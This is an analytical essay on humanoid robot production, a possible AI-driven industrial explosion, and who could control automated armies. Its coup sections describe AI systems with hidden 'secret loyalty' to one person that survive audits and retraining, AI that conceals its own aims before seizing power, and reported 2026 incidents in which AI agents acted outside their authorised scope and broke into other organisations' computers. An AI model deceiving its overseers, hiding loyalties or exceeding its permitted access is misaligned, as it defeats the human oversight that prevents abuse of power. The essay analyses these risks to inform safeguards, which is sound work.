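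The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). That is already more than twice Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 for all of 2025. China expects to make more than 100,000 in 2026, the state-run Global Times reports in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, but it could reach that number only on the most generous way of counting.

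Few of these robots make anything. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth to service work, such as greeting visitors, and expects AgiBot to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Some AgiBot models do load machines and assemble parts for electronics and car-parts companies. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, expects to ship 5,000 industrial humanoids in 2026. But Counterpoint still regards factory and warehouse use as proof of concept and thinks clearer growth is likely in the first half of 2027.

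Robotic arms do most of the work that robots now contribute to building other robots. Factories bought about 570,000 arms in 2025, and on recent trends annual production doubles only every eight years. Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière warn that this growth starts from a tiny base and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Most humanoids are therefore not making other robots.

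Human workers could greatly expand production without waiting for robots. If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They base this partly on past emergencies. American and European shell production, for example, was flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and then grew about 1.7-fold a year.

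Ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with a total staff of 40,000 to 120,000. That staffing estimate could be much too low. The American company Agility plans 500 staff for a humanoid factory of 70,000 square feet, and with that many workers per square foot, the same output would need nearly 800,000 workers. Even that workforce would be small compared with the populations of the countries that could build such factories.

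### The industrial explosion

In Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, the research group Forethought describes what might happen if robots did take over this work. Robot factories would build more and better robot factories, which would build still more. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and they expect three stages:

| Stage | Speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
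| AI-directed human labour | One-off rise in physical output of about tenfold | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
| Autonomous robot factories | Doubling in about a year at first | Output of today's factories, and robots' payback time |
| Nanotechnology | Doubling in days or weeks | Breeding rates of small animals |

In the first stage, AI has overtaken people at office work but robots are still clumsy, so AI tells manual workers what to do. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that good instructions could make each worker about twice as productive and each firm about three times as productive. Office workers who lost their jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold rise in output, which they round to ten. The estimate looks high, because the most productive firms often have better equipment as well as better management, and the new workers would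 need tools and machines too.

At this stage, a ruler would need manual workers more than ever, and they could refuse to work. But Davidson and Hadshar suggest that workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them, and the same equipment would make it very hard for them to organise.

In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. The estimate of a yearly doubling rests on two calculations. The first divides the physical capital in American manufacturing, about $5.4 trillion in 2022, by the value it produces in a year, about $2.6 trillion (the note has billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, the factories would need about two years to produce their own value again. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that running the machines day and night under very capable AI would cut this to a year or less. But manufacturing capital excludes the mines, power stations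 and railways that factories rely on, which would also have to double.

The second calculation estimates how quickly a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the best workers, might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because new factories cost far more when their owners have to recover the money quickly, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers. The result is very uncertain. They give "on the order of a year" for the first doubling in their main text, but a few years at the end of their appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

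Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on evidence from other industries, that the stock of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

In the third stage, machines too small to see would build things atom by atom. Small organisms breed faster than large ones, and fruit flies, which have brains and can move objects, can double in number within days, so complicated machines can be copied quickly. But fruit flies only make more fruit flies, using rotting fruit, while a factory system has to make steel, chips and explosives. Nobody has built even a crude nanomachine that could do this, so the estimate for the third stage is a guess about what physics allows. A ruler would not need this stage anyway, since yearly doubling would already give him far more machines than any army has.

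### Could the whole economy double in a year?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses a method that does count the mines and power stations. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts from the American government's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He assumes that AI can do all human work at a competitive cost and that robots and computers replace every worker. He then calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could expand if it put all of its output into copying itself.

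A version with a single industry shows how this works. Suppose that making one unit of output uses up *a* units of materials, wears out *d* units of equipment, and requires *k* units of machines and buildings to be in place. After replacing what it has used, the industry has 1 − *a* − *d* left to invest, and each extra unit of yearly output needs *k* of new capital. Its growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) / k.

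With invented values of *a* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.6, *g* is 0.67 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.67, or just over one year. If the industry needed twice as much capital, doubling would take just over two years. Binder does the same calculation for 402 industries at once, replacing the single numbers with tables of what every industry needs from every other. It also finds the mix of industries that grows fastest, which has very few restaurants and a lot of machinery, metal and energy.

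Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra people to staff them. Binder says Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, nearly all output could go into growth.

His result changes less than one might expect when he alters the assumptions:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
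|---|---|
| American methods of 2017, everything reinvested | About one year |
| Robots and chips cost ten times as much | Little change |
| Construction delays included | Well under two years |
| Half of output goes to people | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |

These rates are for an economy already reorganized for growth. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and double again in two more. He also thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Growth might still be faster than he estimates, since his estimate includes no new technology and is based on production methods designed for human workers.

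The calculation is weakest in how it treats scarce inputs. If chips or magnets are a small share of total cost, the economy can afford to pay ten times as much for them, but paying more doesn't help when nobody can supply enough in time. Ford had to stop the plant in May 2025 for lack of magnets, even though it could have afforded to pay ten times as much for them. The tables put thousands of different parts into each industry, so one missing part would hardly show up.

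Other economists give the idea qualified support. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments and finds explosive growth plausible but high confidence in it unwarranted, partly because physical bottlenecks remain an open question. All of these results depend on AI that can replace human workers almost everywhere, and Binder himself writes that current systems are "not close" to that.

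William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such growth might be faster under authoritarian governments than in democracies, because authoritarian governments can force their people to consume less and can ignore environmental rules. If output doubled every year, a government that began two years before an equally productive rival would have four times the rival's output.

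### What would robot labour cost?

Forethought has cited an estimate that a robot's work costs about $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1. The lower figure matches Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an article by Benjamin Todd that Davidson and Hadshar also use. The $18 figure doesn't appear in his article, but his numbers produce it almost exactly:

- A $100,000 robot that works without a break for three years costs $3.80 an hour.
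- Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year adds another $3.80.
- The AI that controls it could cost up to $10 at first.
- Electricity costs about three cents.

This comes to $17.63. Todd gets below $1 by assuming that mass production cuts the robot's price to $10,000 or less and that AI becomes about three times more efficient every year, which would make the $10 negligible within six years.

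The $18 is probably too low for any robot available now, since no humanoid works non-stop for three years or matches a human worker's speed. If a robot lasted one year and worked at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $50. But some robots already cost much less than $100,000. Fortune (2026) reports Bank of America's estimate that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. William Blair, an investment firm, expects running costs below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. Banks and investment firms have an interest in making robots sound like a good investment, however.

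A ruler might be willing to pay $50 an hour for a robot that could not mutiny, since he already pays guards more than the market rate to keep them loyal.

### From ten thousand robots to ten million

Suppose a government has 10,000 robots that can build more robots. Ten doublings multiply them by 1,024, to about ten million. This takes ten years if the number doubles every year and five if it doubles every six months. If doubling took a year at first and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, which is within Davidson and Hadshar's range, reaching ten million would take about five years and four months.

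At yearly doubling, and ignoring robots that wear out, the factories would have to build these numbers:

| Year | Built that year | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| 7 | 640,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 10 | 5,120,000 | 10,240,000 |

If robots last three years, the factories would also have to replace the ones built three years earlier, so the last doubling would take about 5.9 million new robots instead of 5.1 million.

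Today's supply of parts is enough for the first six years. In the seventh, production is limited by the supply of reducers, the small gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into the force needed to lift a limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry uses any. But reducers are far easier to make than chips, and the pair think the supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly rose, which would be enough for the tenth year.

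Chips are a more serious obstacle for the economy as a whole. Ten million robots would need only about as many main processors as phone makers use in three days, but an economy run by AI would need vastly more chips for its data centres, and chip factories take a long time to build. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production at the end of 2024. An economy that doubled every year would grow elevenfold in that time. Binder answers that builders can allow for delays by starting early and that the cost matters little. This may be right eventually, but every new chip plant needs machines from ASML and a few other companies, so those companies would have to grow as fast as the rest of the economy.

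Minerals would not limit an army of ten million robots. If each contained ten kilograms of copper, together they would use less than half a per cent of what the world mines in a year. A much larger economy could run short of cheap copper. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels supplying a hundred times today's energy would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and estimated deposits. As they point out, ordinary rock contains far more, but the geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that copper at such low concentrations is bound up inside common minerals, and that extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ore. Replacing copper with aluminium is a better solution, since aluminium is abundant and conducts electricity well. In Binder's calculation, mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in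 its cost slow growth very little.

Power is not much of a constraint on the robots either. Tesla's humanoid uses about 0.3 kilowatts, so ten million of them running constantly would use three gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. The smelters, factories and data centres needed to build and run them would use much more. If Binder is right that electricity generation would take four years to double from today's level, the economy could not double every year at first.

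The process can't start unless robots are dexterous enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare today's general-purpose robots to "an extremely drunk person". The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that humanoids will not learn fine handwork from videos of people, because video doesn't record touch. Binder replies that people with simple hook prostheses have farmed and welded, so a clever controller can do a lot with a crude hand. Binder adds that factories can fix tools directly to a robot's arm. Denain and Rivière also point to robots that do precise work with simple grippers. These replies are fairly convincing for welding and for loading machines, but less so for threading soft cables through a drone's frame or finding a loose connection in a broken machine. Engineers can redesign a drone to have fewer cables, but redesigning every machine in a mine or refinery so that a robot can repair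 it is much harder.

### The last few workers

Binder considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everyone who had lost a job in the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. This is a good answer to economists who think that a few tasks machines can't do would prevent rapid growth. But if production doubled every year, a ruler would need his whole workforce again after four or five years, and all of them would be in jobs where a refusal to work would stop production. He would avoid this only if machines could do the last tasks by then, as Binder expects.

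In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) think such weak links would restrain growth for much longer, although their results are preliminary. When every task is necessary, the slowest one limits total output, however fast the others become.

The same is true of a single factory. Suppose making a drone takes 100 operations and machines do 99 of them. If a person needs one minute for the last operation, 83 full-time workers can finish ten million drones a year. The factory is almost completely automated, but without those workers it would produce no finished drones.

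Whether these workers have real power depends on how quickly the ruler could replace them. Someone can learn to solder a connector in an afternoon, but training an engineer to repair chip-making machines takes years. A stockpile of finished drones would also give the ruler time. If he had enough for a year and new workers took six months to train, he would have little to fear from a walkout. The stockpile would be more useful against unarmed people at home than in a war, where the enemy finds countermeasures within weeks.

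Many of the people who are hardest to replace live in other countries. A ruler cannot conscript ASML's engineers or choose them for their loyalty, and the Dutch government can forbid them to help him. It has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. Such dependence can restrain a ruler for years, but the leverage belongs to foreign governments and companies, which may not care how he treats his own people.

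## Who would control an army without soldiers?

A ruler with drones, whether bought abroad or built by his own robots, would still have to make sure that they obeyed only him. Rulers have always had this worry about human armies, and political scientists' models of it give some idea of what automation would change.

### The guardianship dilemma

Dictators have good reason to fear that their protectors will overthrow them. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a count cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015).

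Dictators would often like to do without the army at home, but Svolik (2012) explains in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that they need it as a last resort. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression but have too few people to stop a crowd of tens of thousands. Tunisia's presidents risked going without that last resort by keeping their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. It never overthrew them, but when protests overwhelmed the police in 2011, the army's chief of staff refused to help and President Ben Ali fled.

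Cuba's governments relied heavily on the army after 1933. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and it did. Batista didn't have to stage a coup because everyone expected that he would win, so counts of coups understate how much power armies have over the rulers they protect.

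Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, finds that open military intervention is most likely when the threat from the masses is moderate. A ruler with little to fear from the public doesn't need the army, and one in great danger gives it whatever it asks for. When the threat is moderate, the ruler and the army test how far they can push each other, and sometimes one of them misjudges and the army intervenes.

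Svolik quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a sultan could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". A machine army would seem to free the sultan from having to persuade even his guards.

### A general's calculation

McMahon and Slantchev argue that the dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, a general's strength *s* is his skill multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guard has strength 1, and an enemy, foreign or domestic, has strength *T*. The general beats the guard with probability *s*/(*s* + 1) and the enemy with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). If he stays loyal and beats the enemy, he keeps his privileges, worth *b*. If he takes over and beats the enemy, he gets everything, worth 1. Attempting a coup costs him *c*. He rebels when

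[s/(s + 1)] × [s/(s + T)] − c > b × [s/(s + T)].

With invented values of *s* = 4, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2, his choices look like this:

| Enemy's strength (T) | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.44 | Rebels |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Just stays loyal |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Stays loyal |

In this model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always give the general few enough resources to keep him loyal. Coups happen when the general knows more than the ruler. The ruler expects a strong enemy and arms the general heavily, but the general then sees that the enemy is weak.

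McMahon and Slantchev also conclude that rulers should hire the most competent general available and limit his resources, rather than choose a loyal but incompetent one. They point out that Saddam Hussein kept or promoted at least 19 of his 27 most senior commanders after the war with Iran. This is only one regime, but it counts against the common idea that dictators have to accept bad officers.

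Automation would remove the general, but anyone able to redirect the machines would face a similar choice, and a coup would be easier for them. A general has to recruit colonels, any of whom might report him, while a programmer who could change whose orders the machines accept might be able to act alone. If the cost of a coup in the example fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the enemy's strength would have to be 28 instead of 4 for the plotter to stay loyal. The ruler could make a coup harder again by watching his few programmers closely.

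The ruler would also have to worry about who told him how dangerous his enemies were. If the company that ran his weapons also supplied the AI that assessed threats, it would know more about those threats than he did. In the model, coups happen only when the general has this advantage over the ruler.

### The new guardians

Guardians don't have to be soldiers. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models how specialised security agencies can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense. In an automated army, at least four groups could do the same:

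| Group | What they could do | How a ruler might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Change whose orders the machines accept | Have separate teams check the code |
| Suppliers | Alter updates or withhold them | Buy from several companies |
| Network operators | Cut the link or send false orders | Use machines that need no link |
| Holders of command codes | Give orders that look genuine | Require several codes for each order |

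Some of these responses make the ruler depend again on people who can refuse orders. If three officers must each enter a code, none of them can steal the army alone, but any of them can stop an attack. If the ruler keeps all the codes himself, nobody can refuse, but a thief needs to rob only one person, and the army may have no commander when he dies. Machines that can operate without a communications link are harder to hijack but also harder to recall.

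Suppliers already have some of this power. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite service around Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. The attack depended on his network, although he was neither a Ukrainian official nor a soldier. A government that relied on one company for its software, satellites and repairs could end up like Cuba's Congress in 1936, which gave in to the army's demands because it had no other army.

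### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could exploit such weaknesses to take over a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They describe three sources of danger.

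Singular loyalty means an AI system openly obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it works for. A leader may get this quite easily, since he already has legitimate authority and can say that his staff should follow his instructions. Secret loyalty means the system has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master. Such a system works like a spy, except that a company could copy it thousands of times.

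The last danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to design weapons, break into computers or plan a political campaign against less well-equipped opponents. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to sell them. They warn that a company could gain power this way without anyone outside noticing.

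These dangers can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI staff openly obeyed him could order them to build secret loyalty to him into the systems he sold to the army. If he alone had access to the best AI, others might not be able to find that hidden loyalty.

Forethought assumes AI far beyond anything that existed in April 2025. This AI would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and could control robots that fully replaced soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues say many researchers and company leaders think such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, though they don't claim that it is certain.

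### Four routes to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to take power with military AI. They have different requirements:

| Route | Likely plotter | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Head of state or senior officer | Autonomous weapons in wide use that put one person's orders first |
| Secret loyalty | Head of an AI company | Autonomous weapons in wide use, and AI that can do AI research with few people watching |
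| Hacking | Anyone with far better hacking AI than the defenders | Autonomous weapons in wide use, with flaws in common |
| Rapid, secret build-up | Head of an AI company, or a ruler | AI that can design weapons, and factories that need few workers |

A president could begin the flawed-command route legally. As tension with a rival country grows, the army might buy robots in a hurry, and the president, as commander-in-chief, might insist that they obey him. Engineers might then train them to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which comes first. If he later ordered the robots to close parliament, they could do it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that under current American law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief.

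The plan's main weakness is that other people have to accept the command rules before the robots enter service. Generals, legislators and engineers would have time to object, but they might not agree on anything better. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that arises even when a human general defies an apparently lawful order to use force that might violate civil liberties at home. Engineers can't program a rule that lawyers haven't settled. Armies may not want a rule for refusing orders anyway. *'I'm afraid I can't do that'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that armies won't accept weapons that refuse orders, because they want machines that act as extensions of their will.

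In a coup by secret loyalty, the head of an AI company first replaces his researchers with AI that obeys him. He has it hide a loyalty to him in the next generation of AI systems, which pass that loyalty on to their successors. Eventually the army buys weapons controlled or designed by these systems. The army tests the weapons and finds nothing wrong, but they will obey him when he orders the coup.

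The plotter must keep the loyalty secret for years, and it must survive every audit and every round of retraining. Everything must then work the first time, because the plotter can't rehearse a coup with the army's own machines. David Parnas made a similar objection to Reagan's missile shield, which would also have had to work without a realistic test. By Forethought's own account, developers in 2025 could already train AI to deceive users about its intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. That could become much harder if a developer had better AI than its auditors.

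A hacker would use superior AI to find flaws in many military systems, then attack them all at once, disabling some and taking over the rest. The same flaw might exist almost everywhere if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons and reused its software. But the attacks would have to succeed at nearly the same time, because if they failed on half of the machines, that half could respond. Defenders with early access to the same AI could also repair the flaws first. Still, the hacker wouldn't need to control every machine, because he could disable some of them, which is probably easier than making them fight for him.

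The secret build-up is the only one of these plans that works without any autonomous weapons in the regular army. In Forethought's example, a company automates its own work, earns trillions of dollars and openly builds huge numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive orders the factories to make tiny drones that neutralise key military and government officials. He would need secrecy only at the end, which makes the plan more believable than a hidden army built from nothing. The plan is still most vulnerable at the factories, which need parts, minerals and power from outside. A government would have years to notice their size and to inspect them or cut off their electricity.

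### How many machines would be enough?

Someone plotting a coup might not need a fully automated army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. Three battalions of 800 soldiers each, or 2,400 in total, are only 2.4 per cent of an army of 100,000. Ukraine already has at least 2,400 ground robots, though people steer nearly all of them and could refuse to take part in a coup.

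Davidson explains these small numbers on the podcast with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. As with soldiers facing a crowd, each soldier's choice in a coup depends on what he expects the others to do, so a plotter has to convince them that he has already won. He can capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support him. Or he can call the commanders together, tell them they have all agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each commander concludes that the others support it. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most soldiers would have preferred the old government.

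A bluff over the radio might not work on machines. If nine-tenths of them followed the law and could tell that the coup was illegal, they would presumably fight the other tenth and win. But Davidson points out that a plotter could succeed with a tenth of the machines if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A cautious designer might well program robots to do nothing in a crisis, because that seems safer than letting them decide who the lawful president is.

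In a partly automated army, robots that would certainly fire could also make the bluff more convincing to the human soldiers. The plotter might still find it harder to keep power than to take it. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where the military handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how it governed.

### Why the rest of the ruling class should worry

The Robot Lords in Smith's essay are a class, but the coups Forethought describes usually leave one person in charge. Rulers have needed ministers, generals and rich supporters, as they needed soldiers, because someone had to do the work. A winner with capable AI could replace all of them, including the allies who helped him take power. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI as a separate challenge from a takeover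 by the AI itself.

Owners and officials would therefore have reason to fear each other's machines. A president with an obedient army could confiscate the robot factories, and the factories' owner could use his robots to remove the president. A rich man who supported automating the police because he was afraid of strikers might be left with nobody to protect him from the president.

Suppose ten people each hold a tenth of a country's wealth and power, and one of them will eventually take everything. If their chances are equal, each can expect a tenth on average, the same as now, but nine of them will lose everything and may be killed. They would do better to agree that nobody may command a machine army alone. But someone who thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of winning can expect half of everything, five times what he has now. Forethought hopes that powerful people will support safeguards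 because they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. That argument probably works best before anyone has a clear lead.

The public sometimes gains when rulers quarrel. Svolik describes how Pakistani prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced his army chief to resign in 1998, soon after winning a landslide election. In 1999, when Sharif was less popular, he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army deposed him. Public support had given Sharif some protection against human generals. It would give a president much less protection against a supplier who controlled automated weapons and needed no one else's cooperation, so the supplier would have little reason to wait until the president was unpopular.

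### The machines might obey nobody

So far, this section has assumed that the machines obey someone, even if it is the wrong person. They might instead pursue aims that nobody gave them. Forethought argues that this would not necessarily prevent a coup. A plotter would be less likely to try one if the machines were obviously unreliable, but if they hid their own aims, he might trust them, take power with their help and then lose it to them. Stix and colleagues worry about the same kind of hidden disobedience inside AI companies, where a system with its own aims could help to build its successors.

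Events in 2026 have made it more plausible that an automated army might not reliably obey its commanders. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. The companies built and ran these agents themselves, but didn't always discover quickly what the agents had done. A general who bought such a system would probably understand it less well than its makers.

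The incidents also suggest that AI is becoming good at breaking into real systems, a skill that a hacker planning a coup would need. But they involved software agents in tests and training, and none of the agents controlled a weapon. Some of the tests were badly set up, and the agents mostly seem to have been pursuing the tasks they had been given, using methods nobody had approved. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that a robot army would rebel. The caution in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* about AI's success in business also applies to its failures in a laboratory.

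Most autonomous weapons today are also much simpler than these agents. A turret that tracks body heat can't plan to escape its owner's control, though it can shoot the wrong person. A ruler who filled his army with such turrets would have little reason to fear losing control of them in this way, but he would still need people to command, move and repair them. To replace those people, he would need AI that could plan and solve problems by itself, which is the kind that has gone beyond its instructions.

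Soldiers have sometimes refused orders, and they are more likely to refuse cruel ones. The public can't count on unreliable machines to have the same effect, because a faulty machine may fail during a routine patrol and then work perfectly during a massacre. If 1,000 robots each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, about 50 would fail, and the ruler could replace them. If they all shared the same fault, there might be a 5 per cent chance that the whole force failed at once. That could bring down the ruler, but it could also leave 1,000 armed robots in the streets that nobody could switch off.

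## Could refusal, strikes or revolt still work against a largely automated force?

A ruler whose machines obeyed only him would still have opponents, and for years he would also need people to operate, repair and build the machines. How much those people could achieve by refusing would depend on how many there were, how easily he could replace them and how long the machines would keep working without them.

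### Refusing to run the machines

Suppose a force has forty technicians, each with a job that nobody else can do. If each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing to help with a massacre, and each decides alone, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. The ruler can cut this risk cheaply by hiring and training a deputy for each technician, which adds forty salaries. A job then goes undone only if both people refuse, and the chance of that happening in any of the forty jobs is 1.6 per cent.

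Deputies are much less useful if people refuse together. Technicians in the same building will hear about the massacre at about the same time, and eighty people can agree far more easily than eighty thousand. But a ruler can also watch eighty people more closely and keep them apart so that none knows what the others will do.

The timing of a refusal matters as much as the numbers:

| Who stops work | When the force weakens |
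|---|---|
| Operators | At once |
| Network staff | At once, unless the machines need no link |
| Mechanics | Within days in a war, weeks or months on patrol |
| Factory workers | Within weeks or months in a war, years on patrol |

In Iran in January 2026, security forces did most of the killing in two days. Operators who refused to fire could have prevented it, but a mechanics' walkout would have come too late to save anyone. So a ruler who automated only the jobs of operators and network staff would remove the refusals most likely to protect a crowd, even if thousands of people still built and repaired his machines. Those people could punish him for the massacre later by striking, but only if the strike lasted longer than the machines could run without them.

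### Outlasting a strike

In an essay for the website UnHerd, Kingston (2025) argues that strikes and walkouts have given people some control over what owners and governments do with industry, and that they will lose that control if they no longer make the weapons. He cites China's "dark factories" as an example, though these plants still employ engineers and technicians. But a ruler may not need fully automated factories to withstand a strike, because the machines he already has will keep working for some time after production stops.

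If a force loses a share *r* of its machines every month and gets no new ones, the share left after *t* months is (1 − *r*)ᵗ:

| Lost each month | Left after 6 months | Left after a year | Left after two years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% | Under 7 months |
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 79% | Nearly 6 years |

Both rates are invented. The higher one stands for an army at war and the lower one for a force that patrols an unarmed population. To have enough machines left after a two-year strike, the ruler at war would have to start with more than twelve times as many as he needed, while the ruler facing unarmed people would need only 27 per cent extra.

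A factory strike could therefore decide a war. Real losses might be well above 10 per cent a month, because a one-way attack drone is used only once. A government that used two million a year would empty a stockpile of 500,000 in three months. But a patrol force would still have almost nine-tenths of its machines after a year-long strike, during which the strikers would earn no wages. A ruler who only wants to repress his own people may not need a fully automated supply chain, so that danger could come sooner than the forecasts about robot factories suggest.

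Mechanics would have more leverage over such a force than factory workers. Suppose that out of every hundred patrol robots, one breaks down beyond repair each month and nine more break down but can be repaired. If the mechanics joined the factory workers on strike, the force would shrink by 10 per cent a month, as fast as the army at war. The ruler could slow this by stripping broken robots for parts or by keeping a reserve in storage.

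Armed resistance would make a strike more effective too. If rebels raised the patrol force's permanent losses from 1 to 5 per cent a month, half the force would be gone in just over a year.

Workers can also strike to disrupt the economy that pays for the force. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff walked out, and for months many hospitals and banks barely functioned. The generals stayed in power, and they controlled the country's large oil and gas revenues, which didn't depend on most of the strikers (Arnold, 2026, *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*). A government that owned automated factories as well as gas fields would have even less to fear from a general strike.

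### Orwell's rule

People who can't win by refusing to work may decide to fight. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, Orwell argued that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

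Besides cost, Orwell considered how easy weapons were to make and supply. Almost any country could make muskets. Rifles were more complicated, but scores of countries made them, and they were easy to smuggle and used little ammunition. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

The rule has a mixed record. Orwell feared that the atomic bomb would rob exploited peoples of all power to revolt, yet dozens of colonies became independent over the next thirty years, and guerrillas outlasted both France and the United States in Vietnam. The bomb dominated war between great powers, but it was no use for controlling a village. Firearms had also spread for centuries without bringing popular rule to Japan or most of Europe. The rule is a better guide to whether a revolt can succeed than to whether democracy will follow.

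Drones are cheap, so by Orwell's rule they should help the weak. Smith's essay on the Robot Lords reached the opposite conclusion, that cheap autonomous drones would free the few from the many. Both could be right, because a rifle needs someone willing to fire it and an autonomous drone doesn't. A government that could afford a hundred rifles for every one the rebels had still needed a hundred men to carry them. A piloted drone also needs a willing person, although that person can do more damage with it. With autonomous drones, a government with a hundred times the rebels' budget could send up a hundred times as many without needing pilots. Whether drones favour rulers or rebels may therefore depend more on whether they need pilots than on what they cost.

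### Myanmar's drone war

Myanmar is an example of a revolt in which both sides still need pilots. The army crushed the protests against its coup and killed more than 500 people within two months. Many protesters then joined new armed groups, which had very few guns and little ammunition, so they converted Chinese farm drones, already common in the country, to carry bombs. *The war from the sky* (2025), by the global conflict monitor ACLED, dates the first reported use to December 2021 and counts more than 2,100 rebel drone strikes by mid-2025. The count leaves out strikes during battles, so the real number is higher.

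The rebels' greatest success began in October 2023, when three long-established ethnic armies attacked the army's bases near the Chinese border. According to Arnold, they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones. Other groups followed, and by the end of 2024 the rebels held over 40 per cent of the country, while the army had stable control of about a fifth. Besides the drones, Arnold credits the years of fighting that had worn the army down, the three groups' good coordination, and the artillery they captured in one battle and used to win the next.

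The army had been slow to see the value of cheap drones because it already had jets. After these defeats it copied the rebels, buying 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China in mid-2024 and setting up a directorate of drone warfare that July. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* quotes an ACLED analyst who says that almost every major battalion now has jammers. One small rebel group told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming.

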